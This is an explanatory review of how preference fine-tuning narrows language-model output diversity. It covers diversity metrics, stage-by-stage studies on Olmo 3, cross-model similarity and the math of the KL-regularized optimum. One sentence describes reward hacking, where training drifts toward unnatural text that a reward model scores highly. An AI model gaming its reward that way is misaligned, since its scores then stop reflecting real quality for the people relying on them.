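# Can preference fine-tuning keep output diversity without losing alignment gains?

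## Preference fine-tuning and how output diversity is measured

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text, and it accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and an assistant such as ChatGPT. Models trained this way follow instructions more closely and refuse more harmful requests, but their answers vary less when a user asks the same question repeatedly. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether anything of value is lost. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because "diversity" can refer to wording or to ideas, and a model can lose one while keeping the other.

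### A model as a distribution over answers

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y to a prompt x, usually written π(y | x).

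Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, A, B, C and D. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Two independent samples match with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. If a model chose evenly among N answers, two samples would match with probability 1/N, so the base model has 1/0.30, or about 3.3, effective answers. This is less than four because the probabilities are uneven, with A the most likely.

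Sampling settings also change the number of effective answers. One setting, temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, while temperature 0.5 squares and rescales them. If each answer is a single token, temperature 0.5 turns the four probabilities into roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 and cuts the effective answers to 2.5, with no change to the model. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, sampled at temperature 1 and regarded this as the best case for diversity, since most commercial interfaces default to settings that favour likely tokens. Users may well see less variety than such studies report.

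### From text prediction to preference training

A base model continues text, which often doesn't answer the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts with such answers and adjust the model to raise the probability of each answer token. The loss is the average of −log π over those tokens, the same loss used for text prediction.

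Preference fine-tuning relies on the fact that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single score r for each answer. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If raters pick answer 1 three times in four, its score should be higher by ln 3, about 1.1. If they split evenly, as they should between any two of A, B, C and D, the scores should be equal. Another language model can replace the human raters, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023).

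In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the sequence of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning standard. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

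Training does not pursue the score alone. The standard objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here the expectation E runs over prompts x from the training set and answers y sampled from π, while π₀ is a reference model, normally the SFT model from which this stage of training starts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference, and its size depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

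KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σ π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

with the sum over all answers y, averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives. Take the four-answer model as the reference. Moving all probability onto A produces a divergence of ln(1/0.4), about 0.92; moving it all onto D produces ln(1/0.1), about 2.3. The weight β converts these figures into reward. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one leaves it free to chase the score. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set β to 0.05, at which the move to A costs less than 0.05 points of reward.

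Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the penalty two purposes in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The first is to keep the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. Without the penalty, training can drift toward unnatural text that the reward model scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. The second is to preserve diversity and stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. However, the formula doesn't measure diversity directly. The penalty compares π with π₀, which is normally the SFT model, so it can't protect variety that SFT has already removed. How much of the remaining variety survives depends on the objective's exact solution.

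Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. For each pair of a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it minimises

−log σ( β · log[ π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ] )

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, and it falls as that gap shifts in favor of the chosen answer. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, and that researchers do not know well where the freed probability goes. This matters for diversity because the freed probability could go to good alternatives or to bad answers.

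Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. RLVR is not preference training, but developers commonly use both on the same model. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines the Olmo 3 models, which also go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from one base model. In several 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into a final one. Comparing a base model with the assistant built on it therefore measures the combined effect of every stage. The effect of preference training can be isolated only by comparing intermediate versions.

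### How researchers measure alignment gains

Alignment gains are the improvements in helpfulness, instruction following and safety that fine-tuning brings. The usual test of helpfulness is a pairwise judgement, in which a person or, more often, a strong language model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between each model's answer and a reference answer to calculate a win rate. The Arena-Hard benchmark similarly compares each model with a fixed baseline on 500 difficult user prompts. MT-Bench instead has a judge model score replies from 1 to 10 on 80 multi-turn questions. Model judges are cheap but biased. Lambert reports that GPT-4 favours long answers and answers resembling its own.

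IFEval doesn't use judges, because its roughly 500 prompts contain constraints that a simple program can check, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. HarmBench tests safety by sending a model harmful requests, for example on cybercrime or misinformation. It reports the attack success rate, which is the share of these requests that draw a harmful answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so this rate means little without a measure of helpfulness.

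Assistant training brings large alignment gains, so a method that restored output diversity by undoing it would be of little use. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) compared base models with their released assistant versions. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, IFEval accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.82 and HarmBench attack success fell from 41% to 4%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.74 and attack success fell from 53% to 23%.

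All of these tests score answers one at a time. On the four-answer prompt, a model that always replied A would score as well as one that varied its replies among all four answers. Zhang and colleagues looked at 67 benchmark papers from two machine-learning conferences and found that over 90% evaluated only a single or best answer. A model's outputs can become much less varied before its scores on such benchmarks fall.

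### Within a prompt and across prompts

A diversity measure assigns a number to a set of texts, so researchers must first choose the set. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they applied a measure to the 16 answers to each prompt and averaged the results over prompts. For cross-input diversity, they applied the measure to a single set of 500 answers, one from each prompt.

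Per-input and cross-input diversity can differ. A model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but a different reply to each prompt, has no per-input diversity but may have plenty of cross-input diversity. A model that opens every reply with the same phrase and ends with the same offer of help loses cross-input diversity even if its ideas vary. Here, output diversity means per-input diversity unless stated otherwise. Similarity between different companies' models is a separate question, because a model can repeat itself without resembling other companies' models.

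### Wording and meaning

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. The ratio has a flaw: longer texts reuse more phrases, so it falls with length even when the ideas are just as varied. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Deshpande and colleagues found that common diversity measures in general favour short text. This matters for preference training in particular, because judges who like long answers can push a model toward writing them, and an uncorrected measure would then report a loss of diversity that is partly a gain in length. The expectation-adjusted version, for which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives the formula, changes the denominator. If the answers contain C n-grams in total and V different n-grams are possible,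 it divides the number of distinct n-grams by

V · [ 1 − ( (V − 1)/V )^C ]

which is the number one would expect to see after C random draws.

Even the corrected version measures only wording, so ten paraphrases of answer A would score well. To measure differences in meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The common measure is the average distance between all pairs of answers, where distance is usually one minus cosine similarity. Kirk and colleagues used this along with a third measure, based on a model that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications mean more diversity.

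Researchers disagree about how well such measures match human perception. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant as showing that their three measures align well with human judgements, while Zhang and colleagues cite the same study as showing that existing measures often correlate poorly with human judgements of content.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had annotators rate 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, then separately for similarity in meaning and form. Embedding similarity correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.417 and with the form ratings at only 0.140, which was not statistically significant. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. Form ratings mostly followed layout, especially whether the answers used lists. One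 pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, yet annotators gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. The sample is small, so the difference between 0.417 and 0.606 may not be exact. Still, embedding distance could stay the same when a model starts using one layout for everything, and it could make answers on the same topic look alike even when they make different points.

Average distance also rises slowly as the number of different answers grows. If N equally likely answers have nothing in common, the average dissimilarity between two samples is 1 − 1/N, so doubling the answers from four to eight raises the score only from 0.75 to 0.875. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: the number of categories (variety), how evenly items were spread among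 them (balance) or how unlike the categories were (disparity). Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. The results also varied with the embedding model. Average distance tracked balance poorly with one model and well with another, so embedding distances from studies that use different models should not be compared directly. The text in these tests consisted of Wikipedia sentences, and it is unclear whether the ranking of measures holds for ten or sixteen answers to a single prompt.

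### Counting effective answers

An effective number, such as the 3.3 calculated for the four-answer model, is easier to interpret than an average distance. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) use the collision probability, which is the chance that two samples are the same, and take its inverse as the number of equally likely choices. They also divide the model's collision probability by that of a target, such as human survey respondents. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the respondents. A ratio below 1 means that the model varies more than they do, which is also an error if the aim is to match them.

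Exact matching is useless for long answers because two essays almost never match token for token. One remedy is to group answers by meaning first, which is implicit in the four-answer example. Another is to replace "same or different" with a similarity between 0 and 1. If A and B are half alike, the collision probability rises from 0.30 to 0.30 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.42, and the effective number of answers drops to 2.4. Either way, rare answers barely affect the measure. An answer with probability 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the collision probability, so a model could stop producing it with almost no change in measured diversity.

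The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, works from a table of similarities between every pair of n samples. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λ gives a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the score is

exp( −Σ λ · log λ )

The Vendi Score of n samples is n when they are all completely dissimilar and 1 when they are identical. For example, suppose ten samples split 4-3-2-1 among answers A, B, C and D, and different answers count as completely dissimilar. The similarity matrix divided by n then has non-zero eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which give a score of about 3.6.

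Both 3.3 and 3.6 are correct. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) connects the Vendi score to Hill numbers, a family of effective counts from ecology that differ in how much weight they give to rare species. Giving every answer equal weight produces 4, the Vendi weighting produces 3.6, and the collision weighting produces 3.3. Users of the Vendi score must also supply the similarity function, so a score based on embeddings misses any differences the embeddings don't capture. The score doesn't measure quality either, so Friedman and Dieng say to pair it with a separate measure.

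### Distinct answers, quality and correct solutions

In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The program compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, then adds it to the first group that matches or starts a new group if none does. The metric, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k samples. For the four-answer model, a perfect classifier would find about 3.5 groups on average in ten samples.

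The real classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 held-out pairs. That accuracy is high enough to distinguish two groups from six, but may be too low to detect small differences. The count of groups also ignores quality, so NoveltyBench adds a utility score. The score assumes that the user asks for another answer with probability 0.8 after each one, and it gives no credit for repeats. If three samples come out as A, A, B, their weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, but the second A scores zero. The user gets about two-thirds of the value that three different answers of the same quality would give.

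Effective diversity, which is different from the effective number of answers, counts variety only among answers that meet a quality threshold. Base models sometimes ramble or ignore the prompt, and these failures tend to differ from one another, so a measure without a threshold can count them as variety. The threshold excludes them, but it makes the result depend on who or what judges quality.

For mathematics and code, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It measures diversity only indirectly. All four answers in the running example are good, so pass@k is 1 for every k, and it would still be 1 if the model only gave A. If a checker accepted only D, one sample would succeed 10% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the model never produced D after training, more samples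 wouldn't help. Pass@k at large k is therefore sensitive to rare answers that barely affect the collision probability, but only on problems where there is a right answer to check.

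## How much diversity fine-tuning removes, and at which stage

Most researchers in this debate accept that assistants produce less varied output than their base models. They disagree about how much diversity fine-tuning removes and whether the loss happens during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the model imitates example answers, or later, when it learns from preferences. The timing affects the choice of remedy because, if SFT removes most of the diversity, a better preference objective can preserve only what remains.

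### Early reports

The debate began with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, Conjecture, 2022), which was mistaken about how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002. It compared that model, which was tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, an OpenAI base model. Asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, that the question has no single answer, and many of its tokens had probabilities above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed text-davinci-002's answers about bugs, and at 1.9 they became incoherent before they departed from the usual reply.

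Janus blamed RLHF for the mode collapse in text-davinci-002, then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* now opens with a correction, though its observations stand. A 2023 reply, also written at Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, explains that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The reply also tested the number prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the fixation on 97 disappeared. After commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both tuned models on a different base model, code-davinci-002, the comparison was expanded to include it. Across four prompts, the base model was not consistently the most varied.

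The reply is thin evidence too. It relies on a handful of prompts and mostly on how evenly a model spreads its probability over the choice of one number. A commenter objected by citing Janus's second-hand report of an OpenAI model that had been over-trained to write positive text. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended up at a wedding party. Such a model could have many likely next words at every step and still reach the same ending, and token probabilities wouldn't reveal it. A later addition to the reply notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF. The two posts make a fair case that SFT alone can narrow a model's output severely, but they don't settle what RLHF adds.

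### RLHF compared with SFT

In a controlled test, Kirk and colleagues trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF. GPT-4 judged the RLHF summaries better than the SFT ones, but they were much less varied for a given post, both in distinct n-grams and in embedding distance. A third measure, based on contradiction and implication, showed no meaningful difference. They found the same pattern in a second model family, OPT, at several sizes.

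Diversity across prompts fell too, though by much less. The researchers compared RLHF with best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This uses the same reward model as RLHF but doesn't change the language model. On the first two measures, best-of-16 answers were about as varied across prompts as ordinary SFT answers, or more varied, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss, and something in the reinforcement learning contributes to it.

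This result covers summarisation only. In initial experiments on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models, and they concentrated on summarisation because its results were the most compelling. They suspected that their diversity measures, which suit answers of about a sentence, were at fault, and noted that RLHF models write longer answers, which can distort the comparison. Another possible reason is that the SFT model in these experiments had learned from outputs of text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained model that featured in the 2023 reply, and may have already picked up some of that model's lack of diversity.

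Kirk and colleagues also tried a heavier KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its more diverse starting point. Performance dropped, as they expected, but so did per-input diversity. They compared RLHF only with SFT, not with the base model, so their experiment can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras included the base model in their comparison. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every training stage. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, fiction and contested value questions. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.6.

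The checkpoints belong to three lineages. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data come from a wider range of sources. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, measured by embedding distance and averaged over the 15 tasks.

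| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In Think, nearly all the loss comes at SFT. In Instruct, DPO removes 23 of the 62 points left after SFT, or more than a third.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. DPO reduced diversity most in news summarisation, while SFT accounted for most of the loss in open-ended writing. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the base model's embedding distance was 0.451, which fell to 0.282 after Instruct's SFT and 0.083 after DPO. On fiction, it fell from 0.540 to 0.276 after SFT, and only to 0.225 after DPO. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, SFT removed more than half of the base model's diversity, and DPO then made almost no difference (0.129 to 0.122). This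 fits the results of Kirk and colleagues, who found a clear effect in summaries and none in instruction following, although the methods differ.

The comparison between Think and Instruct is seriously confounded because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The 38% in the table is therefore the net result of that loss and a partial recovery, with the second round of SFT restoring 40% of the lost diversity on the median task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader data, but they acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have its own dynamics. The experiment doesn't show how much diversity Instruct's data would have removed from the base model directly, but it does show that SFT can raise diversity as well as lower it.

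RL-Zero's 93% also needs a caveat, because on some tasks these models kept the base model's variety but improved little on its quality. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model scored 56% and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, against 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In fiction, an AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, while it preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero also doesn't use preference judgements, so its results can't show how RLHF would affect a base model that hadn't been through SFT.

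The models mostly lost variety of meaning. The Vendi score averaged about 3.4 for the base model and 1.8 for the final models, and for fiction it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Variety of wording increased. In Think's stories, the length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by wording alone, the stories would have seemed more diverse after training.

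Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike only because the model reasons before answering. They suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, then sampled again. They report that no diversity came back, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. The finding that no diversity came back roughly holds for most tasks, but on PRISM, which covers contested value questions, embedding distance rose from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

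Their summarisation figures, however, contradict the general claim. On Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning doubled the final Think model's embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On the two sets of news articles, it rose from about 0.09 to 0.220 on one and 0.167 on the other. The format of the answer clearly affects diversity on some tasks, though the extra variety may be worth little, since summary quality fell sharply on at least one of the news sets.

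### Lost errors and lost correct answers

Fine-tuning can reduce diversity harmlessly by removing wrong answers. To separate this effect from a real loss of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. For example, if the first distance fell by 0.20 from the base model to the final one and the second fell by 0.12, 60% of the drop would persist among correct answers, and the loss of errors would account for the other 40%.

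The share of the drop in diversity that persisted among correct answers varied widely by task: 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. The tasks themselves probably explain much of this variation. An answer passes IFEval if it meets the prompt's checkable constraints, so two correct answers can differ in almost everything else, while two correct versions of a short function have much less room to differ.

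On GSM8K, the absolute loss of diversity was small. The base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. The trained models got about 15 right, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. But the loss can still affect methods that rely on repeated sampling, such as majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers. Voting added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy on GSM8K and 0.4 to Think's. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer test compares models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without its reasoning.

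Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

This method needs a checker, so it can't be used for fiction or value questions, where the drop in diversity was among the steepest. Whether the lost variety was worth having depends on how one defines quality, which is what the argument over effective diversity is about.

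### Stories and survey answers

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten models with stories people posted in response to the same 44 prompts on a Reddit forum for amateur writers. In each comparison, a judge saw a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose narrative was more similar to the reference. Human annotators judged 100 of these triplets, and an automatic method that agreed with them 82% of the time judged 53,240.

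When the reference and one of the candidates came from the same model, that candidate usually won. For most models outside the small Olmo series, it won 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both written by people, the human candidate won only 30.8% of the time, so a model's story was usually closer to a person's story than another person's was. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as a sign that models, especially the largest ones, write near the middle of the human range. A generic story there can be fairly close to every human story even if the human stories are far from one another.

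They also tested the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct. They left out the base model because it couldn't write coherent stories within the word limit. The SFT checkpoint's stories were the least alike of any model's, with a self-match rate of 62.6%. The later checkpoints' stories were more alike, so preference training seems to account for at least part of the loss of diversity in stories.

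In a smaller comparison among Olmo models and people, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the SFT checkpoint's self-match rate from 99.2% to 76.9% but barely affected the other two checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every checkpoint in the Olmo 3 table at 0.6. If the SFT model becomes more varied between 0.6 and 1.0 and the DPO model doesn't, the table understates how much diversity DPO removes at the higher temperatures many people use.

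Fiction written by models repeats even small details. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, generated 20,000 stories from four current models and found that a set of 11 words turned up in 88.3% of them, with little difference between models. The words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and also lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. The stories came from only five prompts, so the percentage may not hold for fiction in general. Hamilton and Mimno trace the words to preference data.

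Survey answers offer a stricter standard than fiction, because researchers know how a population responded. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, asked six models to answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey as personas from 14 countries, each with details such as age, sex and social class. They then fine-tuned each model on real respondents' answers. Their diversity score is the average difference between answers given by personas from different countries. Human respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and all below 11 afterwards.

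Fine-tuning improved the models' predictions of individual answers by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, largely by moving them toward popular answers. The fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than the human respondents did. On a question about attendance at religious services, for example, 39% of respondents gave the most common answer, and the fine-tuned models' responses clustered heavily on it. One version of Gemma-2 gained about two points in accuracy while its diversity score fell from 17.5 to 0.5, which means it gave practically the same answers whichever country it was supposed to represent.

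This kind of diversity differs from the one in the Olmo 3 table because the persona in the prompt changes each time. "Alignment" here also means agreement with survey respondents, which has little to do with helpfulness or safety. All the training was SFT, although the developers of the six models had already fine-tuned them. Murthy, Ullman and Hu reported in 2025 that alignment reduces models' conceptual diversity. Zhang, Xu and Zhang point out that earlier work of that kind mostly examined finished models. Because they did the training themselves, they could show that SFT on human answers is enough to flatten differences between groups, even when the training set contains varied answers.

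### Similarity between companies' models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that users recover little variety by switching between companies' assistants, because different models give similar answers. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, with 50 answers per model and request. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced some identical phrases.

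These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar any two answers to the same request would be. For scale, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding baseline, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

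Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time from 25 models appear to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Across 15 newer models, they found a river in 80.5% of answers and a weaver in 13.6%, with a long tail of other images. In responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, they found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers are very concentrated, but on one idea rather than two. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example makes the problem look worse than it typically is.

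Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers for comparison, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports such a comparison for 23 models in 13 languages. Answers from a single model were more alike than answers from different people in every language. A fairer test is to compare answers from different models with answers from different people, and the models' answers were still more alike in every language except Basque. Average similarity was 0.857 within a model and 0.750 between models, so switching models adds variety, but most pairs of models still gave more similar answers than people did.

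Embedding similarity captures only part of what readers notice, as Qiu and colleagues found in their study of human ratings. They went on to compare 18 models on 25 separate measures. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_intra is the average distance between one model's answers to a prompt, D_inter is the distance between different models' answers to it, and D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if switching models adds no variety and 0 if different models' answers are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, which gives an N of about 0.91. N was 0.34 for BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and only about 0.1 for the stock phrases that open and close answers. Models tend to make similar points in different words and with different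 mannerisms.

The 0.91 figure has the same weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues identified, because most random pairs are pairs of responses to unrelated prompts and are bound to be far apart. Compared directly, the distance between models was 74% greater than the distance within a single model.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five open-weight model families from 2024 to 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21. The distance between models fell 10% when measured with embeddings, but rose by about the same amount in a sentence-by-sentence comparison. Model sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the trend can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

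Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages. The embedding distance between the two was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so most of the convergence in meaning after SFT came with DPO. Some of the same researchers built both models, and overlapping data may explain part of this convergence. But the models diverged in form. Their use of headers and their stock openings and closings began to diverge during SFT and differed even more by the end of training.

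## The view that the training objective itself produces narrow outputs

One explanation for narrowing is that the objective of preference fine-tuning has a narrow optimum, so a perfectly trained model would repeat itself even with unbiased raters and an accurate reward model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this view in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that, under common settings, unlimited computing power and high-quality data wouldn't help, because the optimal solution is itself a collapsed model.

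### The optimum of the objective

If training maximised expected reward alone, the best model would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model explored every possible text.

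The standard objective also has a KL penalty, which changes the optimum. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Now define a new distribution,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

Only the last term depends on the model being trained. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. DPO has the same optimum.

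Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model π₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and π\* is the posterior. In their view, this explains why training with a KL penalty preserves the fluency and diversity of the original model. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The difference comes down to β, which determines how strongly the evidence counts. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves

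log[ π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ] = log[ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

### Equal scores and small differences

Suppose all four answers in the running example score 1. The reward term cancels out, and the optimum is the base model's own distribution, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, whatever the value of β. If the base model also rambled sometimes and the rambling scored 0, training would shift probability from the rambling to the good answers, but A would still be four times as likely as D. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is the usual situation in RLVR, where every correct answer gets the same reward, so training doesn't make an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

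This result is weaker than "designed to mode collapse" suggests. The model has 3.3 effective answers both before and after training, so the objective failed to correct an existing imbalance but did not narrow the outputs.

Unequal scores do create new narrowing. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than the others', its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, it rises above 0.999, because the reward difference multiplies A's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues regard β = 0.001 as a common setting, and there the same difference multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

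An answer that the base model did not prefer can also come to dominate. If D gets the extra 0.1 instead, its probability at β = 0.1 is 0.23, compared with 0.34 for A. The two are equal at β ≈ 0.07, and at β = 0.01 D has more than 0.999. Lowering β therefore shifts the model from the answers the base model preferred to higher-scoring ones, and the output is varied only at intermediate values of β.

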